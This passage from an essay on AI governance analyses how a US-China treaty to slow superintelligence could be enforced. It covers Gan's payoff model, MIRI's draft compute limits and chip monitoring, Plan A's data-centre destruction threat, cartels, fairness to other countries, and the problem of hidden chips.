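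| 85% | 2.72 | 1.08 | To do the opposite of the other |
| 70% | 2.24 | 1.56 | To hold back whatever the other does |

At 70 percent, a state has no reason to race, whether from temptation or fear. At 85 percent, cheating still yields 0.22 more than complying, but the cheated state now prefers waiting (1.08) to racing (1.0), so its threat to restart is no longer believable. A limit that only partly works would need some other punishment to enforce it.

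The main way to keep the head start small is to limit computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many, so companies could keep running existing models but could not train new ones of that size. The draft would also move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. MIRI calculates how long a cluster would take to reach the training limit:

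| Cluster size (in H100s) | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

Better algorithms would shorten the two years that inspectors have to find a cheater with 16 chips. MIRI cites an estimate that such improvements cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, 16 chips could do in 81 days what had previously taken two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient, although that ban would be harder to verify than a limit on chips.

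Limits on new chips would also keep the response window open longer. If an agreement halved the growth in computing power that Gan assumes, the follower's window would stay long enough for at least 38 months instead of 18.9, which is longer than the planned 36-month pause.

Hardware could enforce some limits automatically. A June 2025 paper by James Petrie and colleagues on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" proposes adding a second processor that checks an AI chip's work against agreed rules. A sealed case would protect both from tampering. MIRI's draft mentions two blunter options. Each country could have a switch that permanently disables the other's monitored chips, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences.

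Licences that expire would make punishment more believable, because the injured state would only have to do nothing. But they would let a government shut down its rival's AI industry over a tariff or a dispute about Taiwan, so each country would have to trust the other not to misuse the power. They would also require new chips. MIRI thinks today's chips would probably not withstand tampering by a determined state.

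### Making restraint worth more

Countries can also make an agreement more attractive by sharing its benefits. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and in return got access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency both promotes that technology and inspects its use, which is one reason many proposals for AI governance borrow from the agency.

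Shared technology can also help a cheater. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A benefit is safer to share if the provider can withdraw it, as it could with access to an AI service that runs in its own data centres. Losing a benefit worth 0.5 would hurt a cheater as much as a sanction of 0.5, and the provider would only have to stop supplying it.

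Gan proposes shared safety research as another benefit. In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate. If the agreement required both to do the same amount of safety research, a simulated 36-month pause would carry about a third less risk of catastrophe. With the illustrative payoffs, that reduction lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises R from 2.5 to 2.6. Compliance becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, so cooperation remains possible until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. There would still be a gain even if checking the safety research made monitoring up to 27 percent more expensive.

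This result assumes that the extra safety disappears if the agreement breaks down, but a state cannot take back knowledge it has shared. Suppose the same research also reduced the risk of catastrophe by a third when one or both states raced. Then T would rise to 3.52 and P to 1.38, and the chance of detection needed for deterrence would rise from 32 to 43 percent, because cheating would also have become safer. Gan's model also leaves out the fact that some safety research makes AI more useful. Sharing safety research may still be wise, since it makes a catastrophe less likely whether or not the agreement holds, but it could make the agreement harder to enforce.

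The two states also have to decide how to divide the benefits. Suppose the United States expects 60 percent of the control over advanced AI if both race. An agreement could preserve that advantage or give China a larger share. By Gan's formula, the chance of detection needed to deter each side would be:

| American share under the agreement | To deter the United States | To deter China |
|---|---|---|
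| 60% | 17% | 43% |
| 52% | 32% | 32% |
| 50% | 36% | 29% |

An agreement that preserved the whole American lead would give China a strong reason to cheat, and inspections would have to be good enough to deter it. At 52 percent, the same inspections would deter both countries. The United States would give up about 0.3 compared with keeping its whole lead, but it would still get more than twice what it would get from a race.

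### Limiting the loss from a broken promise

A state can protect itself by taking small steps and continuing only if its rival does the same. Suppose the two states divide Gan's agreement into ten equal steps. A state that complies with one step while its rival cheats loses 0.04 compared with racing, instead of the 0.4 it would lose if the agreement were not divided. The cheater gains 0.07, but if cooperation then ends, it loses 0.15 for each remaining step. It therefore forgoes 1.35 in later benefits if it cheats on the first step, but nothing if it cheats on the last. For this approach to work, the two states would need to keep adding steps, and cheating on any single step could not allow a decisive advance.

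MIRI sketches a path that begins with the United States and China making a joint declaration on responsible AI and promising not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, warn each other about major training runs and exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems. They would negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying them only after taking these steps. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles the proposed communication channels.

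The draft applies the same approach to registering chips, but starts with the most dangerous clusters. Governments would begin monitoring clusters with more than 10,000 H100s on day 1, those with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100. The rest would take up to two years. This order would quickly reduce the threat from known data centres, but each government would have to open its largest sites before it could be sure that its rival had no hidden ones.

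### What MIRI's draft would do about a violation

MIRI's draft agreement would last indefinitely and keep its limits until governments considered superintelligence safe to build. It would give most decisions to an Executive Council whose two initial members, the United States and China, would both have to agree. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection at 24 hours' notice, demand that the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions.

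These procedures would not work against either of the council's members. China could refuse to approve an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block a finding that it had cheated. Each would still have its own intelligence and all the data the agreement's technical staff collected, so the injured side might have good evidence of a violation but no joint decision to act on.

In that case, the draft lets a country act alone by imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotaging or bombing an AI project. The country would have to state its targets and the conditions for stopping, and the other members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. Clear conditions could make such an attack less likely to start a larger war. But a government that had already broken its promise not to build superintelligence might also break its promise not to retaliate, so the threat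 would still depend on the attacker's willingness to risk nuclear war.

The rules for withdrawal have a similar weakness. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip factories. A small country might do this under pressure, but a great power that left to race would have no reason to give up the chips and factories it needed. The draft acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce.

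*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids the veto. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and most decisions need only a majority. Eight members could therefore vote to send inspectors into China or the United States. But a great power that expected to be outvoted might ignore the decision or refuse to join, as the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan. Both versions therefore depend on the consent of the great powers.

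### Plan A and its threat to destroy computing power

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as an attempt to slow the development of superintelligence, because the group does not think people can prevent it. Companies would keep improving their AI within a limit that the United States and China raised together, then pause once the AI matched top human experts. All leading companies would also have to publish their algorithms.

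Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, explains that the plan does not call for a longer freeze because treaties tend to fall apart, hidden projects would have more time to succeed, and ordinary hardware would eventually become powerful enough to train dangerous AI. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's writers individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

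Plan A includes a punishment designed for great powers. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's army could reach them. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, if the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to take over the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy the data centres first. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. The plan's term for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". A fight over data centres in a third country would probably carry a lower risk of nuclear war than an attack on the Chinese or American mainland.

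In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat, because the injured state would lose its own data centres too. Fear of retaliation, which discourages a nuclear attack, would also discourage a state from punishing a cheater.

Gan's payoffs can show how much the threat relies on a low cost. Suppose the United States cheats and China discovers it. China can race, for a payoff of 1.0, or trigger the destruction at a cost D. If the destruction has a probability p of restoring mutual restraint and otherwise leaves China in a race, it is worthwhile only if

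1.5 × p > D.

If it works half the time, China should accept a loss of at most 0.75. But to stop the cheater from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots and lose its own. Davidson thinks these could make up most of the physical economy by then. China might also end up in a worse position to race. Under the plan it would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but the reserves each country kept in storage would leave it with only a tenth as much.

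The plan would also make cheating faster. Davidson estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A burst of AI-driven research that would otherwise take a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheater could also immediately use every published technique that the agreement banned.

Most of that growth would come before the pause, and the plan forecasts that computing power will grow by only about 26 to 100 percent a year from 2034 to 2040. In the middle of that range, it would double about every 18 months, a third of the rate Gan assumes. The window in Gan's example would then take at least 57 months to shrink to the critical length, almost the entire five-year pause. But the pause in Gan's example comes much earlier, when AI can only automate machine learning engineering. In the same model, AI at the level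 of top experts would do research ten times as fast, so a pause at that level would leave far less time to respond.

Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres if they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. It would also conflict with the two presidents' reported understanding on military AI. Davidson's other, more practical suggestion is that governments freeze the number of chips first and let AI improve slowly through better software. If this proved unsafe, they could add chips later, whereas a government that had already built thousands of data centres would struggle to get rid of them.

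*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different problem, which is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements without threatening to destroy computing power. In the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents disagree over whether to ban a new kind of AI that learns on the job, and they bargain and yell until Xi agrees. A reply from the plan's side says that muddling through with transparency would still be better than the current situation. That may be true, but a government is unlikely to make its economy vulnerable to its rival without knowing how the two would settle an ordinary dispute. China might also prefer to destroy everyone's data centres if its economy depended on them less than America's did.

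### What two great powers can enforce together

The United States and China could enforce limits on other countries much more easily than on each other. They would also have to restrain other countries, because MIRI expects that if only these two stopped, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

| Response to a violation | Against a weaker state | Against the United States or China |
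|---|---|---|
| Official finding | Both powers can agree on it | The accused can block it |
| Refusing to supply chips | The state has few other suppliers | The accused has its own chip industry |
| Sanctions | The two largest economies take part | The accused is one of the two and can retaliate |
| Force | Nuclear retaliation is unlikely unless the state has nuclear weapons | Nuclear retaliation is possible |

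Under joint sanctions, a country could not turn to one power for what the other withheld, the way Russia turned to China after 2022. The dilemma among punishers would also be easier to solve. Suppose each power gains 0.5 if a third country's project is stopped, but loses 0.3 by taking part in the effort. The effort works only if both take part. Each power then nets 0.2 if both act and loses 0.3 if it acts alone, so it will act if it expects the other to.

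The superpowers sometimes cooperated like this during the Cold War. In August 1977, a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and South Africa abandoned the site after Western governments put pressure on it. But South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons, and North Korea has kept its own even though China voted for UN sanctions against it. Joint pressure is stronger than pressure from one side, but a determined government can resist it.

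Vaynman and Volpe doubt that inspectors could verify limits on AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they suggest that leading states and firms form a "cartel". The closest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which both superpowers belonged. A cartel's members could watch one another's sales of chips and access to models without examining every computation in one another's data centres. They would also share an interest in keeping the technology from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that catastrophic attacks would become easier if AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists were widely available.

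Members of any cartel have an incentive to sell more than their share. China could win allies by offering AI that the United States would not, and some Chinese companies already release models that anyone can download. More importantly, restricting outsiders does not change the payoffs between the members, so a cartel could stop a third country from spoiling an agreement but would not make the United States or China more willing to keep one.

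### Fairness to the countries left outside

Other countries may object to rules made by the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI. MIRI's draft lets other members suggest amendments but gives those two the final decision, and it denies large AI clusters to countries that do not join. India has refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the treaty lets some states have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. An AI agreement could cause similar resentment, and a government that considers the rules illegitimate has less reason to report violations or stop smuggling.

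The Montreal Protocol suggests offering outsiders something in return for joining. Under Plan A, other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the best AI and a share of the wealth it created, but little say in decisions. They might accept this if they had no realistic chance of building the technology themselves. Russia, France and Britain would be harder to satisfy, because they have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council. MIRI expects such countries to join only if doing so serves their interests.

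Taiwan would need a special arrangement. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state, so it could not simply sign the agreement. MIRI proposes following the precedent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to it, but promises to follow its principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

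Citizens may also object. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that Plan A would give governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI. Verification methods that reveal only whether a computation broke the rules would reduce this danger, but citizens would have to trust their own government to use them.

### Hidden chips and new technology

Any agreement that relies on controlling hardware has to account for chips that inspectors can't find. MIRI estimates smugglers had brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by 2025. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5 percent of all AI chips. If the world has about 20 million leading AI chips, as Epoch AI estimates, the other 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips.

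These hidden chips would be a greater threat to MIRI's plan than to Plan A. If each was only as powerful as an H100, together they could reach MIRI's training limit in less than an hour. Such a run would not necessarily be dangerous, since companies have already trained larger models, but the cheater could repeat it or continue for months while no one else advanced. Plan A tolerates more hidden chips because the legal projects keep advancing. Plan A estimates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, although *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

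China's growing chip industry could also weaken controls that rely on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. A treaty could put inspectors in Chinese factories, but if the agreement collapsed, China would need fewer foreign chips than it does now. Researchers might also find a way to build advanced AI without large numbers of specialised chips. MIRI says its agreement would then need new rules and might be much harder to enforce. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about seven. Another discovery of that size would let a cluster of 16 chips reach in about 100 days what MIRI's limits were meant to keep two years away.
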